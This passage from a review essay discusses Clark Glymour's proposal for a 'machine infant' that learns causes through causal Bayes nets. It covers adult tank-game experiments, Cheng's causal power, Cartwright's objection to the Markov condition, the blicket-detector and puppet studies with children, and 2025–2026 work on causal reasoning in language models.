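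Glymour also gives no rule for forming more abstract features, such as "discomfort" from hunger and a wet nappy. He cites unpublished work by Yunnwen Lien and the psychologist Patricia Cheng, who found that adults use causal and statistical information to form such categories and apply them in new situations. Their work shows that people can form these categories, but a programmer would still need to know how they do it.

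### The tank game

Glymour's main evidence that people reason in this way comes from an experiment by A. G. Baker and colleagues (1993), who thought it showed the opposite. Adults played a computer game in which they tried to get a tank through a minefield. Each game had 40 trials, and on each trial the player chose whether to camouflage the tank. Sometimes a plane appeared. In one version, the tank got through on 75 per cent of the trials with camouflage and 25 per cent of those without. It got through whenever the plane appeared and never otherwise.

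Players rated the effectiveness of camouflage from −100 to +100. Baker and colleagues took the correct answer to be the difference between the two success rates, which is 0.5, or 50 on this scale. The mean rating was 6, or 0.06. The researchers concluded that a strong cause makes people underestimate a weaker one.

Barbara Spellman, a former student of Cheng's, argued in 1996 that people judge a cause while controlling for other possible causes, and Glymour makes much the same point in terms of diagrams. With or without camouflage, the tank got through when the plane appeared and failed when the plane did not. The plane therefore screened off camouflage from success, so a rating close to zero for camouflage was correct for anyone who thought the plane was a cause.

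The computer first worked out whether the tank would get through and then showed the plane accordingly, so the plane was not a cause. The plane and success always coincided, so players could not tell from the data which caused the other. Only the cover story led them to treat the plane as a cause.

Glymour's defence of the players is only partly convincing. They chose whether to camouflage the tank, so their choices were interventions, and camouflaging it tripled its chance of success. By his own theory, they should have concluded that camouflage helped, perhaps by bringing the plane. Their answer was right only if "effectiveness" meant the effect of camouflage with the plane held fixed. Glymour allows for this reading, but thinks it more likely that the players believed camouflage did nothing.

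The result also does not distinguish his theory from its rival, the Rescorla–Wagner model, which would eventually give camouflage a strength of zero too because the plane predicts success perfectly. The experiment is good evidence that adults consider other possible causes, but weak evidence that they use the Markov condition to do so.

In 1996, in the only direct test that Glymour knew of, Hashem and Cooper gave medical students information about associations among two or three features and asked them, in effect, to draw the causal diagram. The students did poorly with three features. Glymour replies that a computer algorithm did about as badly in important cases, because the samples contained misleading near-independencies. He adds that people usually do better when they watch events than when they read numbers.

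### How strong is a cause?

Learning that an arrow exists is different from learning how strong it is. Glymour thought Cheng had the most sensible account of how people judge strength. She defined a cause's power as the probability that it would produce its effect if no other cause were present.

Suppose other causes produce the effect with probability b, and the cause in question produces it with probability p, independently of them. The effect then occurs with probability b + p − bp when the cause is present and b when it is absent. Solving for p gives:

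p = [P(effect | cause) − P(effect | no cause)] / [1 − P(effect | no cause)]

In Cheng's invented example, 95 per cent of smokers and 90 per cent of non-smokers get lung cancer. The difference of only 0.05 makes smoking look almost harmless because just 10 per cent of smokers would have escaped cancer without smoking. Smoking gives cancer to half of that 10 per cent, so its causal power is 0.05/0.10, or 0.5. This figure also applies to populations with different background risks. If 20 per cent of non-smokers got cancer, one would expect 60 per cent of smokers to get it.

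Peter Spirtes pointed out to Glymour that Cheng's model is a causal Bayes net with a particular rule for combining causes. Glymour then extended the model to longer chains and to causes that work by more than one route. The formula works only if the cause is independent of the other causes. In the 100-night example, it gives kicking a power of 0.65 if one ignores crying and zero if one holds crying fixed. A learner therefore needs to know at least part of the causal diagram before the formula is useful.

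### Cartwright's factory

All of this depends on the Markov condition, and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright doubts that it holds in general. In *Causal Diversity and the Markov Condition* (1999) and elsewhere, she imagines a factory whose process is genuinely random. Each day it operates, it makes a chemical with probability 0.8, and it releases a pollutant on the same days it makes the chemical. The factory causes both, and neither causes the other. If the factory screened them off from each other, as the condition requires, both would occur on 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 per cent, of operating days, but they occur together on 80 per cent.

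Glymour objects that the factory does not exist, and that imagining it no more refutes the condition than imagining something that accelerates past the speed of light refutes relativity. He challenges readers to build a real, feedback-free system that violates the condition even after they account for all the causes, and predicts that they will fail with light bulbs, household chemicals or a computer. Apparent violations usually arise because someone has left out a common cause, lumped together different values of a variable, mixed different kinds of system or drawn a biased sample. He compares the condition to the generalization that rabbits lack opposable thumbs, which could conceivably have an exception but is still sensible to rely on.

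This answer is reasonable if the condition is a working assumption, and a machine infant needs nothing stronger. The answer does not show that Cartwright's factory is impossible. Daniel Hausman and Woodward (2004) also doubt her claim that the condition typically fails when a chance process has by-products.

Cartwright also argues that even if the condition is true, populations often mix different causal structures, which makes the methods uninformative. Glymour replies with cases where they worked. From 45 observations of grass in the Cape Fear estuary, he and his colleagues inferred that only acidity, out of 14 measured variables, directly affected its growth. The biologist who had collected the data thought salt mattered too, but a greenhouse experiment in the biologist's thesis supported the inference. Glymour concedes that with many social data sets the programs cannot yield any causal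 conclusions.

### Innate or learned?

Glymour says that if babies are small scientists, they "use" the Markov condition, but this does not show that the condition is innate. A learner could discover it from experience in a world that had no hidden common causes and where the learner could manipulate any feature directly. He doubts that a baby's world meets those requirements. *Rabbit Hunting* leaves the question open. Infants may be born with an idea of causation that includes the condition, or they may meet so many instances of the condition while learning causes that it and causation become one concept.

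Wu (2026), in *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes*, explains why better statistics alone will not settle how a machine infant could learn causes. Bayesian updating specifies how a learner should revise the probability of a causal hypothesis, but not how the learner came to understand such hypotheses. Cheng assumed that her theory describes something innate. Noah Goodman, Tomer Ullman and Joshua Tenenbaum (2011) went further with a model that starts with a meaningless symbol and learns laws that make the symbol represent interventions. Wu accepts that this is real learning, but points out that the model also starts with logic, probabilistic dependence and detectors for cues such as agency.

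Wu also asks, following David Hume, where people get the feeling that an effect had to follow its cause. Glymour's machine could predict and plan without that feeling. It would still need some initial features and a way to tell its own actions from other events, but the model of Goodman and colleagues suggests that a machine need not start with a concept of intervention. Their result shows what a machine can learn from such a start, but it does not establish what babies have at birth.

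Even with the right starting point, the procedure finds causal links only a few features at a time, but by age six Madelyn had joined what she knew about people, objects and their powers into a more or less coherent whole. Glymour acknowledged that his procedure could not fully explain this, and wrote that he hadn't "a clue as to how" she did the rest.

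## Experiments with children and what followed

Glymour ended his essay hoping that psychologists would find out how children learn causes. He warned that very few experiments had looked at whether even adults use conditional independence, and that babies are "a lot tougher to work with". By the time the essay appeared in 2000, he and Gopnik were working on such experiments with preschool children.

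### How the collaboration began

In *Causal Models and Cognitive Development*, Gopnik (2021) says the idea was hers and that she suggested to Glymour in a 1989 email exchange, more than ten years before the essay, that children might do something like Bayes net inference. He replied that Bayes nets did precisely what people couldn't do. By the late 1990s, on her account, the idea seemed worth testing, and they decided to try it on children.

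The collaborators presented parts of their joint work at a philosophy of science congress in Kraków in August 1999, before the essay was published. The following year, Gopnik and her students went to Berkeley's computer science department each week to discuss *Causality*, a new book by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who had developed much the same mathematics as Glymour's group. Gopnik gives Pearl most of the credit for what followed and does not mention Glymour's essay, though she was writing for a volume in Pearl's honour.

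The essay reached psychologists mainly through a book. In *The mind's arrows*, Glymour (2001) titled chapter 2 "Android epistemology for babies" and discussed the frame problem in chapter 3. When Gopnik, Glymour and four colleagues published their full theory of children's causal learning in 2004, they cited the book but not the essay. The essay was an early published statement of the programme, which also grew out of Gopnik's suggestion, Pearl's work and experiments already under way.

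Two members of this unlikely partnership, Gopnik and Schulz (2007), joked about it in *Causal Bayes Nets for Dummies, The Psychology of Causal Inference for Nerds*, an invented correspondence between two graduate students whose advisers are making them attend the same workshops. The philosophy student cannot see how "sprogs" of three or four could use Bayes net algorithms when bright undergraduates are hopeless at probability. The collaborators' serious answer was that children make these inferences unconsciously, just as they see depth, so difficulty with a statistics course is little evidence of how someone learns what a light switch does.

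That answer makes the theory possible but gives no reason to believe it. In *An elusive target*, Towl, Halvorson and Craver (2003) called Glymour's book highly original but complained that he had developed his psychological model "with minimal attention to evidence concerning human causal inference". The same complaint applies to the essay, which relied largely on reinterpreting one experiment with adults. The experiments with children provided much better evidence.

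### The blicket detector

The blicket detector is a box that lights up and plays music when someone puts certain blocks on it. The experimenter tells the child that these blocks are blickets and that blickets make the machine go. A hidden assistant controls the box, but neither children nor adults guess this. Blickets look like any other blocks, so children can identify them only by watching what happens when blocks are put on the box.

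Gopnik, David Sobel, Laura Schulz and Glymour (2001) used the box to test three- and four-year-olds on two blocks, A and B. Sobel, Joshua Tenenbaum and Gopnik (2004) used it to study backward blocking, in which people revise their opinion of one possible cause after seeing what another does on its own.

| Task | What the children saw | Called A a blicket | Called B a blicket |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cause | A alone: on. B alone: off. Both, twice: on | 96% | 41% |
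| Two causes | A alone, three times: on. B alone: off, then on twice | 97% | 81.5% |
| Backward blocking | Both, twice: on. A alone: on | 99% | 31% |
| Control for backward blocking | Both, twice: on. A alone: off | 6% | 100% |

In both the one-cause and two-cause tasks, the machine came on all three times A was on it and two of the three times B was. Children called B a blicket 41 per cent of the time in the one-cause task, half as often as in the two-cause task. If they had merely counted how often the machine came on with each block, they would have given the same answers in both tasks. Even 41 per cent is rather high, perhaps because young children tend to say yes. When the researchers made 30-month-olds choose one block, 78 per cent of the choices in the one-cause task were A, while choices in the two-cause task split almost evenly.

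Children might still have been associating the word "blicket" with the music, without thinking that the block caused anything. To test this, the experimenter put B on the machine and nothing happened, then took it off and put A on, which started the music. She put B back beside A while the music played and asked, "Can you make it stop?" The children removed only A 75 per cent of the time. In a version where B also worked by itself, they most often removed both. They had never seen anyone stop the machine by removing a block, so they could not have been copying the experimenter or repeating an action that had worked before.

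The Rescorla–Wagner model could still explain how the children learned which block worked. If the learning rate is high (αβ = 0.9), A has a strength of about 0.92 and B about 0.02 after the four trials of the one-cause task. A child who treated those strengths as causal and assumed that removing a cause stops its effect would also pass the stopping test.

Backward blocking is a harder test for the model, because the model changes the strengths only of cues that are present. The last trial, with A alone, should therefore not affect a child's opinion of B. But children called B a blicket 100 per cent of the time if A alone had failed to make the machine go, and 31 per cent if A had worked. When asked to make the machine go themselves, they put B on alone 84 per cent of the time in the first case and 19 per cent in the second.

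A Bayesian learner would do something similar. Suppose each block has an even chance of being a blicket, one blicket is enough to start the machine, and nothing else starts it. There are four equally likely possibilities: neither block is a blicket, only A is, only B is, or both are. When the two blocks together start the machine, the first possibility is ruled out, and the probability that B is a blicket rises to two thirds. If A then starts the machine alone, the remaining possibilities are that only A is a blicket or that both are, so the probability for B falls back to one half. If A doesn't start it, B must be a blicket, and the probability rises to one.

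The children's answers do not show that they used this method rather than another. The youngest called B a blicket 50 per cent of the time, as the calculation predicts, but the average was lower. A learner who relied only on the Markov and faithfulness conditions, and ignored how common blickets were, would conclude that B was not a blicket. That learner would also need some way to justify drawing firm conclusions from four trials, such as treating each trial as if it were a hundred.

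A modified form of associative learning also remains a possible explanation. Other psychologists had already added a term to the Rescorla–Wagner model that weakens a cue when the outcome occurs without it, which produces backward blocking. Some evidence suggests a similar effect in rats, although nobody has shown a rat using it to devise a new action.

### The puppet machine

With the blicket detector, children know from the start that the blocks are the possible causes and the music is the effect. Schulz and Gopnik wanted to know whether children could work out which of two simultaneous events caused the other. They built a small stage with puppets made of coloured balls on sticks that a hidden mechanism could move together.

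In the first study, sixteen 4-year-olds learned that a "special" puppet always makes the other one move. They watched two puppets, X and Y, move together several times. Then the experimenter visibly pulled Y up and down while X stayed still. If Y were the special one, X would have moved too, so the special one had to be X. Children chose X 78 per cent of the time, and 84 per cent in a version with three puppets. In control conditions, where the experimenter put a rock in front of the other puppets instead of pulling them, children chose X 31 and 34 per cent of the time, no better than chance.

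The result had a simpler explanation. Since a special puppet *always* moved the other, one failure ruled out Y and left X as the only answer. The researchers therefore ran a second study with 32 four-year-olds, in which special puppets "almost always" made others move and the experimenter asked about each puppet separately.

Half of these children saw the puppets move together five times by themselves, and saw the experimenter pull Y once without moving X. The other half saw the experimenter pull a puppet, U, all six times, and its partner moved with it five times. The puppets moved together equally often in both groups, but in the first group the experimenter intervened only on the one trial when they did not move together. Ten of the 16 children in the first group consistently denied that Y was special, but only one of the 16 in the second group denied that U was. An associative rule that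 ignores the difference between pulling a puppet and watching it move cannot explain this result.

In a preliminary third study, pulling either puppet failed to move the other, though they had moved together before. Asked why they had moved together, 9 of 16 children mentioned something hidden, such as "your hands" or "you behind there". None did so when pulling only one puppet had failed. Glymour's machine infant would need to make this kind of inference to an unseen common cause. But the sample was small, and the researchers had not yet run a control in which the experimenter merely pointed at each puppet.

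Cheng argued that her theory could also explain children's judgments about the puppets if children first ruled out one causal direction by deduction and then estimated the strength of the other. Her explanation still requires children to treat interventions as special, which is the point that matters most to Glymour.

### Babies, actions and modules

Glymour's sketch was about infants, but the youngest child in these experiments was 30 months old. Evidence from younger children only partly supports him. Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*, describe an experiment where 24-month-olds watched a hand push a toy car into a block, which made a light come on. The toddlers then pushed the car themselves to get the light. When the car moved on its own, they learned to look towards the light but did not push the car. Children do not seem to infer new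 interventions from correlations alone until about age four.

This is a problem for the machine infant, which learns from associations whether or not anyone's actions produce them. The blicket results do not support this model, because the experimenter puts every block on the box, and toddlers learn more easily from human actions. A better model of a baby might start with what people do and later extend the same reasoning to other events.

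Babies learn from their own actions much earlier. In the 1970s, Carolyn Rovee-Collier tied a ribbon from a mobile to the feet of three-month-olds, who kicked to make the mobile move. In later work, babies alternated between kicking and keeping still, as if comparing the results. They were learning what their kicks did, but this doesn't show that they can discount a misleading association.

The experiments also do not decisively refute the modular view. They rule out the idea that preschoolers have only a few inborn causal beliefs, or learn causes only from cues such as contact, since both blocks touched the box and looked alike. But the collaborators proposed that children have a specialised system for causal learning and might be born with some rough causal diagrams. A defender of modules could accept such a system as one more module. Glymour thought the test that would count was a child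 growing up with a different everyday physics, and no child in these studies did.

### What one diagram cannot represent

By 2021, according to Gopnik, dozens of laboratories had produced hundreds of such studies. Low-income children in Peru and in the American preschool programme Head Start did as well as the usual middle-class samples. Children could also learn general kinds of rule. Under an "or" rule, any one blicket starts the machine, while under an "and" rule it takes two together. Preschoolers were sometimes better than adults at recognising the "and" rule.

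These successes made the search problem more pressing, since a child cannot check every possible diagram. One proposal is that children sample hypotheses, trying a few at a time, partly at random. Another is that they create the evidence they need. Gopnik remembers remarking during the early blicket experiments that computers had the advantage of not constantly trying to grab the blocks. Schulz and Elizabeth Bonawitz later found that grabbing could be useful, because children's play often includes actions that show which of two things is the cause.

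Yiu and colleagues suggest that children search for "empowerment", a measure of how much information an agent's actions provide about their outcomes. They showed 80 children aged five to ten, and 120 adults, three machines that turned a star into another star. One always produced a star of the same size, another produced stars of random sizes, and the third produced a star whose size matched the slot the original went into. If someone uses three slots equally often, empowerment is log₂3, or about 1.6 bits, for the matching machine and zero for the other two.

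When the researchers added an extra-small slot to each machine and asked for an extra-small star, 46 per cent of the children and 81 per cent of the adults chose the right one, where guessing would give 33 per cent. When asked which machine they would keep for work, 49 per cent of the children chose the matching machine, but they split almost evenly when asked which they would keep to play with. The even split is awkward for the theory, which was meant to explain play in particular. The participants were also much older than the children whose learning the theory is supposed to explain.

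Bayes nets have had more difficulty modelling how children understand other minds, the subject on which Gopnik's original case was strongest. Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026), in *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought*, describe an early success, a 2006 model by Noah Goodman and colleagues. The model starts with a four-node network in which people act on the true state of the world and, after observing behaviour, moves to a five-node network in which people act on beliefs that may be false. Madelyn made the same change. A program that makes it in response to evidence is much closer to what Glymour wanted than a timetable of stages.

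But a network with a fixed set of nodes describes one sort of situation, while a child who understands belief can apply the idea to any number of people. Tenenbaum and colleagues therefore proposed "causal grammars", higher-level rules such as "beliefs and desires cause actions", which generate a suitable network for each case. These grammars cannot handle reasoning about reasoning, as when Alice wonders what Bob thinks, but probabilistic programs, which combine ordinary code with random choices, can handle it.

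Chandra and colleagues think programs on their own are too permissive. Suppose Zoe wants to meet Ali but doesn't know which bar he will choose. In a general probabilistic language, a programmer can easily write a model in which Zoe's wish influences Ali's choice, so that they almost always meet. The researchers' language, memo, has built-in terms such as "thinks" and "chooses" and rejects a model that makes Zoe clairvoyant. They propose that a theory of mind is a language of this kind, and that children's theories could be simpler versions of it. Their account of how a child would get from one language to the next is still mostly a suggestion.

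Similar limits appear outside psychology. Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, point out that someone who knows what cups do can guess what bowls do, and that standard causal models can express such analogies only awkwardly, if at all. Reasoning by analogy is part of what Glymour could not explain about how Madelyn fitted her causal knowledge together.

### Is the centre still nearly empty?

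In 2000 Glymour called the centre of android epistemology "nearly empty" and remarked on the lack of funding, but the remark about funding is now out of date. DARPA, the American military's research agency, has supported the Machine Common Sense programme, and Gopnik's group at Berkeley took part. She says that causality and cognitive development were central to the programme, which helped to pay for the star-machine experiments.

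There are also many tests. *ACED-Bench* (2026), which evaluates how AI agents gather and use causal evidence, cites several other benchmarks from the same year, including CausaLab and CausalDS. *REASONING GYM* (2025), a collection of training problems with answers that a computer can check, includes a blicket detector task in which a model sees which objects activated the detector and predicts what another combination will do.

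Most of this work tests or trains general-purpose models, whereas Glymour wanted a program that begins roughly where a baby does, learns from the data a baby gets and makes a baby's mistakes along the way. A language model has usually been trained on a great deal of text about causes, and perhaps about blickets, before it is tested on a blicket detector task.

Claims that AI cannot learn causes also go out of date quickly. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) summarises the earlier results. In 2022, agents trained by reinforcement learning could learn causal structures like those in their training but not new ones, and the language models GPT-3 and PaLM could not infer causal structure from observations. By 2025, language-model agents reliably found "or" rules but failed on "and" rules, much as adults tend to. In December 2025, Yiu and colleagues wrote that language models had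 "very limited" causal abilities, citing work from 2021 to 2024.

Results from 2026 are more mixed. In *Learning Mental Models From Unreliable Evidence* (May 2026), simple agents built on GPT-5.2, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek V3.2 consistently completed a causal task in under 15 attempts when the evidence was reliable, without keeping explicit hypotheses. When the evidence was less reliable, models that did keep hypotheses resembled children in one respect, which was that completing the task and generalising from it did not reliably go together.

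*Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (June 2026) used an unfamiliar "nexiom detector" to reduce the influence of what people and models already knew. Adults who chose their own tests did well on "and" rules, so their earlier failures probably came from having to watch someone else's demonstrations. Language models did not consistently benefit from choosing their own tests and still trailed the best human explorers on "and" rules. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) examines a possible reason, confirmation bias, by having models alternate between testing objects on a detector and stating their current guess about the rule.

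These studies tested models available by June 2026, so the failures they report are weak evidence of what newer models can do.
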